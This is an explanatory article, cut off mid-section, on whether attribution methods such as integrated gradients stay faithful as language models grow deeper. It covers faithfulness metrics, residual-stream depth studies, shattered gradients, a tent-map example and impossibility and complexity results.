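# Can interpretation methods built for shallow recurrent and Transformer models be adapted to deep language models?

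## What attribution is and what depth changes

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a language model, the parts are words or tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it). Many of these methods were developed for images or for small language models with one to four layers of computation between input and output. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that methods from computer vision are hard to apply directly to text because words are discrete units. Current language models also have dozens of layers, in some cases more than ninety. Researchers still compute the same scores on these deeper models, but it is not clear that the scores mean the same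 thing.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the film-review phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as one of its running examples. The correct label is negative, but the paper's fictional classifier gives negative a probability of only 0.18 and positive 0.82. Suppose an attribution method returned these illustrative scores for the positive label: handsome +0.40, but −0.05, unfulfilling −0.15, suspense +0.08, drama +0.04. According to these scores, "handsome" caused the mistake, while "unfulfilling" counted toward the negative label but too weakly to prevent it.

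Whether these five scores are true of the classifier depends on what happens inside it. The scores sum to 0.32, the difference between 0.82 and the 0.50 that the classifier might give to an empty sentence, which is the neutral input, or *baseline*, against which one measures contributions. Several attribution methods guarantee that scores add up this way, a property called *completeness*. But completeness is not enough, because five equal scores of 0.064 would have it too and would be useless. Looking sensible to a reader is not enough either, since the reader may have no idea how the classifier works.

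### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for this problem. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

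For this reason they want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. If people could tell which explanation was right, they would already understand the model and would not need one. In the film-review example, a person would probably mark "unfulfilling" as the decisive word, but a faithful attribution has to differ because the classifier got the phrase wrong. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites work on higher-stakes cases, in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's use of race or gender from the people relying on it.

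Nobody can read off a model's "true reasoning process" and compare it with the scores, so researchers test consequences instead. If a word really mattered, deleting it should change the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, turned this idea into two measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the attribution ranks highest. Then

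$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. High comprehensiveness is good, since deleting the words hurt the prediction. Low sufficiency is good, since the words alone nearly reproduce it. Say that deleting "handsome" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.82 to 0.41, and that "handsome" on its own yields 0.78. Comprehensiveness is then 0.41 and sufficiency 0.04. A rival attribution that put "drama" on top might score 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 and 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27, and would lose on both counts. For methods that give every token a score, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results, so that the measure covers the ranking as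 well as the first pick.

Their results show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they compared several ways of scoring tokens for the same classifier. Attention weights, which the classifier computes to combine information from different positions, agreed best with the evidence that people had marked (0.244, compared with 0.186 for random scores). But their comprehensiveness was only 0.036, barely above the 0.029 of random scores. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered versions of the input, agreed less well with people (0.208) but reached a comprehensiveness of 0.213. This measure somewhat favors LIME, which derives its scores from the effect of altering the input, because comprehensiveness measures nearly the same effect.

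Deletion tests can also miss words that a classifier uses, which will matter for deep models. In "a handsome, gripping drama" either adjective might be enough for a positive label, so deleting one changes little, though the classifier may use both. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to an assumption behind every heat map of word scores, that the parts of an input contribute independently. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree for particular models, tasks and inputs. There is no agreed scale for this. Lyu and colleagues found that authors typically use a single test that they chose themselves, and that results from different studies are often incompatible.

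### LSTM layers and Transformer layers

Most of the early attribution work on text used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries two vectors along: a cell $c_t$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is the layer's output at step $t$. With $x_t$ for the current input, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

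where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are *gates*. The network computes each of them from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ and squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. A stacked LSTM feeds the hidden states of one layer into the next as inputs. For attribution the awkward part is the multiplication. Gate and content both depend on the words, and a method has to settle how to share the credit for a product between its two factors.

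The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, drops this step-by-step memory. Each token position has a running vector, and the vectors of all positions together form the *residual stream*. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ takes the stream $h_l$ and adds to it twice:

$$a_l = \text{SelfAttention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

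$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

*Attention* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over the positions available to it, then returns the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The *feed-forward block*, written MLP above, then transforms each position separately through a small nonlinear network. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce the *logits*, one raw score per possible output. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

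Norm stands for *layer normalization*, which recentres a vector and rescales it to a standard size, or for a common variant that only rescales. It looks like a technicality, but the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one component depends on all the others. Its place in the layer also matters. *Mix-LN* (2024) gives the two usual arrangements in one line each, with $F$ for attention or the feed-forward block and LN for the normalization:

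$$\text{Post-LN}(x) = \text{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{Pre-LN}(x) = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$$

BERT, the Transformer encoder that Google released in 2018, uses Post-LN. The Llama and Qwen models discussed below use Pre-LN.

### Depth in layers and length in time

Depth here means the number of layers, although both recurrent networks and Transformers can also perform long chains of computation without many layers. In a one-layer LSTM, the first word of a forty-word sentence passes through about forty updates before the network produces its final state. Every update applies the same weights, and the memory cell can carry content along with little change if the forget gate stays near 1. Extra layers, by contrast, have their own weights, and each one transforms the output of the layer below. In a Transformer, one attention step connects the first word to the last however long the text is, and only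 the number of layers determines how many steps can follow one another during a single pass. A Transformer that generates text also receives its own earlier output as new input, which lengthens the chain without adding a layer.

By that measure, models have become much deeper since the early attribution papers. An LSTM of 2016 to 2018 typically had one or two layers. ELMo, a widely used language model of 2018, had two. Google's 2016 translation system was unusual in having eight in its encoder and eight in its decoder. BERT-base has 12. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists 28 layers for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 48 for the one with 14 billion and 64 for the one with 32 billion. Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose weights Alibaba published in April 2025, has 94. Developers have a reason to add layers, since Csordás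 and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for other aspects of scale.

### How more layers could spoil a score

Many attribution methods replace a nonlinear step with something simpler, such as a straight-line approximation or a rule for dividing credit. A shallow network has few such steps, so the errors may be tolerable, but they can compound as layers are added. If each layer's approximation preserved 98 per cent of the right answer and the losses never cancelled, 96 per cent would remain after two layers, 78 per cent after the 12 layers of BERT-base and 15 per cent after 94 layers. Real errors partly cancel, so this is a bad case rather than a forecast, but it shows why a method that looks nearly exact on an LSTM could fail on a large model.

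Mixing causes a different problem. At the input, the vector at the position of "drama" represents only that word. After one attention step it also contains information from "handsome" and "unfulfilling", and by the tenth it has been repeatedly combined with vectors that were already mixed. A score for that position in a late layer is therefore no longer a score for the word "drama". DeYoung and colleagues suspect that this mixing is a main reason why attention weights so often fail as explanations.

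The number of routes from input to output also grows with depth. Each half of a Transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal can pass through the half-layer or go around it. Not counting heads and positions, one layer has four routes, BERT-base has about 17 million ($2^{24}$), and a 94-layer model has about $4 \times 10^{56}$ ($2^{188}$). No method can inspect that many routes one by one, so methods have to combine the routes' contributions. Contributions of opposite sign may then cancel in the total, or the scores may be large even though the net effect is zero.

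Later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. When this happens, a deletion test understates how much the deleted part contributed.

All four worries are based on the architecture, so they give reasons to expect attribution to degrade but do not establish how much. Surveys often treat the matter as settled. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that techniques for simpler models often fail to transfer to language models, but it cites attention, parameter counts and emergent behaviour together as the reasons, and depth is only one of the things that changed. How much depth itself should matter depends partly on what the additional layers do.

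### How much the late layers contribute

Since about 2025, several groups have reported that the later layers of large models contribute less than their number suggests. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) reports that nearly half the layers in popular model families, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, are less effective than expected, and attributes this to Pre-LN. A short calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an intuition for why. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 80 layers its length is about 9, and adding another vector of length 1 barely changes its direction. A late layer would need a much larger output to have as much influence as an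 early one.

The same imbalance appears in the derivative, which describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. For Pre-LN, this derivative is the identity matrix plus a term that passes through the normalization. As the stream grows, normalization shrinks that term, so the derivative approaches the identity and changes in the input pass through the layer almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues argue that such layers contribute little to training. To fix this, they divide the output of each normalization by the square root of the layer's index, and they report better results in models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

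How literally to take "close to the identity" depends on how fast the stream grows. The theorem, as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates it, assumes independent Gaussian inputs and weights and a variance that grows exponentially with depth. In the calculation above, with independent unit vectors, the variance grows only in proportion to depth. The 2026 paper also reports controlled experiments, independent of the theorem, in which deeper models made poorer use of their layers. However, these experiments held width fixed, so the deeper models also had more parameters.

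Csordás and colleagues studied trained models, chiefly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They compared the size of each layer's addition with the size of the residual stream. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. If the stream's growth were the only cause, the ratio would decline gradually, so the sharp drop suggests that the two halves learned different functions during training. The direction of the additions also changed around the midpoint, from mostly opposing what the stream already contained to mostly strengthening it.

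Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time, passing its input straight on, and measured how much the additions of all later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changed much of what followed, while skipping a late one changed little. When they skipped a late layer only for earlier tokens, the computations for later tokens hardly changed. But late layers mattered about as much as early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. They conclude that the second half of the network refines the current prediction in many largely independent steps. A layer can still change the logits even if its derivative is close to the identity and it hardly affects neighbouring layers.

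For word scores, the most relevant of their experiments is a smaller one on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replaced the stream at one token's position with an average, uninformative vector, layer by layer, to see how long the model needed that position. In an arithmetic question, the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the network, after which the replacement had minimal effect. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that sums derivatives along a path from a baseline to the real input, gave a similar picture. The agreement is reassuring mostly because the replacement test intervenes on the model, while integrated gradients is one of the methods whose behaviour at depth is in doubt. If the pattern is general, most of the movement of information out of the input words is over by the midpoint, and the mixing that threatens word scores happens in about half the layers.

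These findings rest on a small sample. Most of the main results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the skipping experiments record the maximum effect over prompts and positions instead of the average. Hu and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, adding a second mathematics set and a test of everyday language understanding, and found the same two phases. Where the change between phases occurs depends heavily on the measure. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on the language test, the switch from erasing to strengthening comes after 69 per cent of the layers. When the stream is decoded into a prediction at each layer, the five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five only after 97 per cent. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable, and one measure placed the transition in a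 1.5-billion-parameter model at 7 per cent on one dataset and at 75 per cent or more on the other two.

By any single measure, the switch comes at roughly the same relative depth as models grow, so the number of layers before it grows too. Csordás and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained linear maps from the 28-layer Qwen2.5 model to the 48-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as though the larger model had spread similar work over more steps. This should help attribution slightly, since smaller steps should be easier to approximate one at a time, but there are more of them. Even on the lower estimate, the 32-billion-parameter model has 44 layers before the switch, between three and four times as many as BERT-base has in total.

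## Gradients and integrated gradients in deep networks

Gradient methods are among the oldest attribution methods for neural networks and the easiest to apply to larger models. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, also gives the derivative of an output with respect to the input, and it works the same way through two layers or ninety. The result is hard to interpret because a derivative measures the effect of tiny changes in the input, which can differ from a word's whole contribution to the prediction. The two are the same in a linear model, but every nonlinear layer can increase the difference between them.

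### From plain gradients to integrated gradients

Let $F(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the logit of the predicted class. A language model first turns every word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and $x_i$ stands for one of these numbers. The plain gradient is

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

To get one score per word, researchers combine the values for all the numbers in its embedding, for example by adding them up.

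*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used the absolute value of this derivative to study three small sentiment classifiers: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. For "I hate the movie", all three had their largest gradients at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network had large gradients only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently labeled "though the plot is interesting" positive when given that clause alone. It must therefore have relied on the first clause, which the gradients missed. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear models.

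Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, $x_i \cdot \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this product is exactly what each input adds to the output. In other models it need not be, and layer normalization can distort the product further. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

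Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

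Completeness fixes only the total credit, so any path from baseline to input satisfies it, though different paths divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with zero as the baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over both orders of switching the inputs on gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

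SmoothGrad averages in a different way. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the derivatives of an image classifier fluctuated sharply between images that looked identical to a person. They therefore added random noise to the image $n$ times and averaged the gradients:

$$\hat g_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

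Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The evaluation was by eye, so it measured plausibility. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noisy copies can also lie outside the range of valid inputs. Of the four methods, only integrated gradients satisfies completeness for nonlinear models in general.

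### An example of what depth does to a slope

A simple function called the tent map shows how stacking layers can make gradients useless. On inputs between 0 and 1 it is

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1/2 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{if } x > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

A layer with two ReLU units can compute the map exactly, as $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1/2)$. Passing the input through $L$ identical layers therefore applies the map $L$ times. Each layer doubles the number of straight pieces and their steepness, so the result is a zigzag of $2^L$ pieces whose slopes alternate between $+2^L$ and $-2^L$. The table compares two inputs that differ by 0.001.

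| Layers | Straight pieces | Gradient at 0.300 | Gradient at 0.301 | Output at 0.300 | Output at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +2 | +2 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 32 | −32 | −32 | 0.400 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −1,024 | +1,024 | 0.800 | 0.224 |

With ten layers, gradient times input is about −307 for one input and +308 for the other, although the function's output stays between 0 and 1. Both gradients are correct, but each is the slope of a piece less than 0.001 wide, which has almost nothing to do with why the output is 0.8.

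Integrated gradients corrects the size of the score. With 0 as the baseline, where the output is also 0, it gives 0.800 and 0.224, the actual differences in output. But this holds only for the exact integral, and practical implementations approximate it by sampling the gradient at a limited number of points. The path from 0 to 0.3 crosses about 307 pieces, so 50 evenly spaced samples miss most of them. Of the 50 sampled slopes, 27 are positive and 23 are negative, giving a score of 24.6 instead of 0.8. The number of pieces doubles with every layer, so at 20 layers the same path crosses more than 300,000.

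Completeness at least makes this error visible, because 24.6 is clearly not the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. They usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the difference in output, but needed 100 to 1,000 for Google's 2016 translation system, an unusually deep LSTM. They attribute this to the network being highly nonlinear. Its recurrence may have contributed as much as its depth.

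SmoothGrad does worse on the tent map. If the noise spans many pieces, the rising and falling slopes cancel and the true average is nearly zero. But averaging 50 sampled gradients of ±1,024 gives a random error of around 145, so the score would be mostly noise. SmoothGrad also lacks completeness, so there is no total to check the score against.

Even when the integral is exact, a positive integrated gradients score does not mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and averaging along a path cannot change that. Suppose the input to the ten layers is the average of two features, $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. Integrated gradients divides the output of 0.8 between them in proportion to their values, which gives $x_1$ a score of +0.53. Yet raising $x_1$ by 0.002 lowers the output to 0.224.

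The tent map shows what stacked layers can do, but it is an extreme case because every layer folds the whole range of its input, which ordinary training doesn't require. Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 that the number of straight pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

### Shattered gradients

How close real architectures come to this depends largely on *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer's residual stream. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed gradients at 256 evenly spaced input values for small networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input value to the next. With 24 layers and no skip connections, they found what they called *shattered* gradients,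 which looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input value didn't help predict the gradient at the next.

Their theory explains the effect by counting paths. A gradient in a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output whose units are switched on. Two typical inputs share half of their active units in each layer, so the share of active paths they have in common halves with every layer. The correlation between their gradients is therefore

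$$\frac{1}{2^L} \quad \text{without skip connections,} \qquad \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^L \quad \text{with them.}$$

Skip connections help because both inputs always share the path that bypasses each layer. After ten layers, the correlation between their gradients is about 0.001 without skip connections and 0.056 with them, so skip connections alone slow the loss of correlation but don't prevent it.

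The correlation falls much more slowly when each layer also normalizes its input before transforming it. It is then roughly proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$. They then measured gradients in image classifiers with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The gradients quickly lost their structure with depth in networks without skip connections, but networks with them still had visible gradient structure at 50 layers.

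None of these networks was a language model or used attention. They used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a group of examples, whereas Transformers rescale values within each vector. The theory also applies only to random weights before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Still, the arrangement with the slow decay, in which a layer normalizes, transforms and adds, is the Pre-LN arrangement used in Llama and Qwen. By analogy, their gradients should be far better behaved than the tent map suggests.

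In a related architecture, Balduzzi and colleagues could completely stop the correlation from decaying with depth only by making each layer's contribution ever smaller, so that every layer approached the identity. Being close to the identity makes a layer contribute little, but it also keeps gradients stable. If many of the weak late layers in large language models are close to the identity, they should disrupt gradients less than their number suggests.

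### Paths between words

Integrated gradients have a problem with text that they don't have with images. An image halfway between a photograph and a black baseline is a darker photograph, but a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a baseline is usually not the embedding of any word. A model is trained only on the embeddings in its vocabulary, so its gradients elsewhere may have little to do with how it processes language. Sundararajan and colleagues used the usual baseline, an embedding of all zeros, and acknowledged that it was not a valid input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that, to be faithful, an attribution should rely only on altered inputs of a kind that the model's training supported.

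Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays near real words. Starting from the input word, their algorithm picks a similar word from the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every coordinate lies between the input word and the baseline, and repeats the procedure from the anchor. Because the points $x^1, x^2, \dots$ are unevenly spaced, the score weights each gradient by the length of its step:

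$$\text{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k)$$

The method was tested on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, with three sets of film reviews. The reported results were better than those of other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of single sentences from reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.310 with this method and 0.248 with integrated gradients.

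The evidence that staying near words caused the improvement is weaker. Across the nine combinations, the average correlation between closeness to words and one of the deletion scores was only 0.32, and in one case it was −0.68. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary produced most of the gain on IMDB, a set of longer reviews. When Sanyal and Ren inserted extra points to compute the integral more accurately, the completeness error fell from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but the deletion score became slightly worse.

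Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objected that both earlier methods move all the words toward the baseline at once, so the points along the way can form sentences with a different meaning or no meaning. His method, SIG, moves one word at a time and keeps the others unchanged. It also uses the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. The padding token fills unused positions, and he describes it as untrained, while BERT's training puts the mask token in place of random words. He repeated the comparison with both baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2, where higher is better.

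| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The path through real words beat the straight line with the padding baseline, as Sanyal and Ren had found, but did worse than the straight line with the mask baseline. For ordinary integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered more than using a path through real words. However, most current large language models generate text from left to right and have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard recommends the padding token, the baseline with which integrated gradients performed much worse.

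SIG is almost unaffected by the choice, but it has a simpler equivalent. Its scores are complete only for one word at a time. The values for the coordinates of word $i$ add up to

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This is the change in output when the mask token replaces the word, which one could compute without gradients by masking the word and running the model again. Enguehard then rescales all the scores in a sentence by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. An exact SIG score therefore ranks words just as masking them one by one would, so its good results in tests that remove or mask words are unsurprising. This equivalence is useful in deep models because the difference between two outputs does not depend on how the model behaves at points between the two inputs. It also means that SIG shares the weakness of single-word deletion when two words can each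 stand in for the other.

SIG also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one modest graphics processor. Using 10 steps instead of 50 reduced the computation and lowered comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 only from 0.392 to 0.373, still above integrated gradients with 250 steps.

All of these results come from sentiment classifiers, and DistilBERT has six layers, half as many as BERT-base. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another interpolation path that stays near real words, extends the tests to question answering, and reports better scores on almost every measure.

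### Tests on larger models

Researchers have since tested gradient scores on much deeper models, usually to compare attribution methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) included gradient times input in a comparison across six language models, but used only seven prompts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used 500 examples and two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 (32 layers) and Qwen 3 (36 layers). Organizing an existing attribution method's scores in a graph, as the paper proposes, improved all five methods it was applied to in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11 per cent on average. This improvement shows that the original scores left out something relevant to the output, but not how accurate either version is or whether more layers made the original scores worse.

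The measures can also favor one method over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that some tests remove words with a probability that depends on their scores. A method that gives high scores to many words leaves more of the text in place, and the model can keep its prediction for that reason alone. The paper proposes measures that keep the expected amount of remaining text constant. Under these measures, some methods found a few words that were enough for the prediction, while others spread their scores over most of the text without separating important words from unimportant ones.

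Csordás and colleagues found that integrated gradients agreed with an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. This is more direct evidence about integrated gradients, but they did not test whether the scores ranked the words correctly.

### An impossibility theorem

Better paths and more steps can make integrated gradients more accurate, but even an exact score leaves some questions unanswered. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method that is both complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

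The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the current input, for example that raising a feature increases the output or that it decreases it. The user sees only the attribution. Let *specificity* be the probability of correctly accepting the first description when it is true, and *sensitivity* the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favorable model. For any rule that the user might follow,

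$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The tent map shows why. At an input of 0.3, two layers and four layers both produce 0.8, and both produce 0 at the baseline, so integrated gradients must give them the same score of 0.8. But the slope at 0.3 is −4 with two layers and +16 with four, so a small increase in the input lowers one output and raises the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both. Such a model can be built by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline.

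The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. It also requires a family of models rich enough to include functions that have the behaviour in question near the input and a couple of linear pieces elsewhere. According to the paper, a similar result should hold for discrete inputs with more than a few values. Depth matters only because it makes the family richer, and for ReLU networks a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs is enough. The theorem therefore does not show that integrated gradients work on shallow networks but fail on deep ones.

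The theorem is about the worst case, so training might still produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't rule this out, so they tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could identify the direction in which to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. None of the datasets contained text, so we still don't know how far training helps for language models.

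Another defence is that a complete score is meant to describe the change from a baseline, not the effect of small changes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that the size and sign of a score have meaning because of completeness. This is right relative to the baseline, and the 0.8 in the example is the correct change in output from it. Comparing with a baseline may also be more natural for text, because the word "handsome" can't be increased by one per cent, and a user is more likely to ask what would happen without it. But when a sentence has several words, completeness guarantees only that their scores add up to the total change, so a single word's score may not match the effect of removing it.

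Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. If the output cannot change faster than the input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. But in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out such a guarantee for a prompt of even a few hundred tokens.

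## The same methods tested on shallow and deep models

The tent map and the impossibility theorem do not show how often gradient scores fail in language models trained in practice. The cleanest test would run the same methods on models that differ only in their number of layers. Most experiments instead compare a recurrent network with a Transformer, and these differ in much besides depth. Theorists have also asked whether deeper networks are harder to explain regardless of the method.

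### The cost of exact answers

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure how interpretable a type of model is by the computation needed to answer questions about its predictions. Their models take $n$ yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and return a yes-or-no label. They study three main questions:

- *Minimum change*: can changing at most $k$ features change the label?
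- *Minimum sufficient reason*: do $k$ or fewer features fix the label, whatever the values of the others?
- *Counting completions*: if some features stay fixed, how many settings of the others give a positive label?

One type of model is more interpretable than another on a given question if answering that question for the first type belongs to a strictly easier class of computational problems.

In a linear classifier, scores for single features are enough to answer the first two questions exactly. If the label is positive, a feature's score is its weight, with the sign reversed when the feature is absent. Changing the $k$ features with the highest positive scores and rerunning the classifier shows whether $k$ changes can overturn the label. For networks with several layers of ReLU units, the same question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can answer it quickly in every case. Unless P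 = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no fast attribution method can always rank features so that changing the top $k$ shows whether the label can be overturned. The proof holds for networks with only a few layers, so this limit applies to shallow networks as well as deep ones.

To separate them, Barceló and colleagues treat $k$ as a small number and look at how computing time grows with the rest of the problem. A text of 300 words has about 4.5 million sets of three words and about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ sets of ten, so trying every set quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows. Some NP-complete problems have algorithms that avoid this growth and stay manageable while $k$ is small. Others apparently don't, and complexity theorists sort these into a hierarchy of classes. Barceló and colleagues use a version of the hierarchy, W(Maj)[$t$], that corresponds to logical circuits of depth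 $t$ built from majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1.

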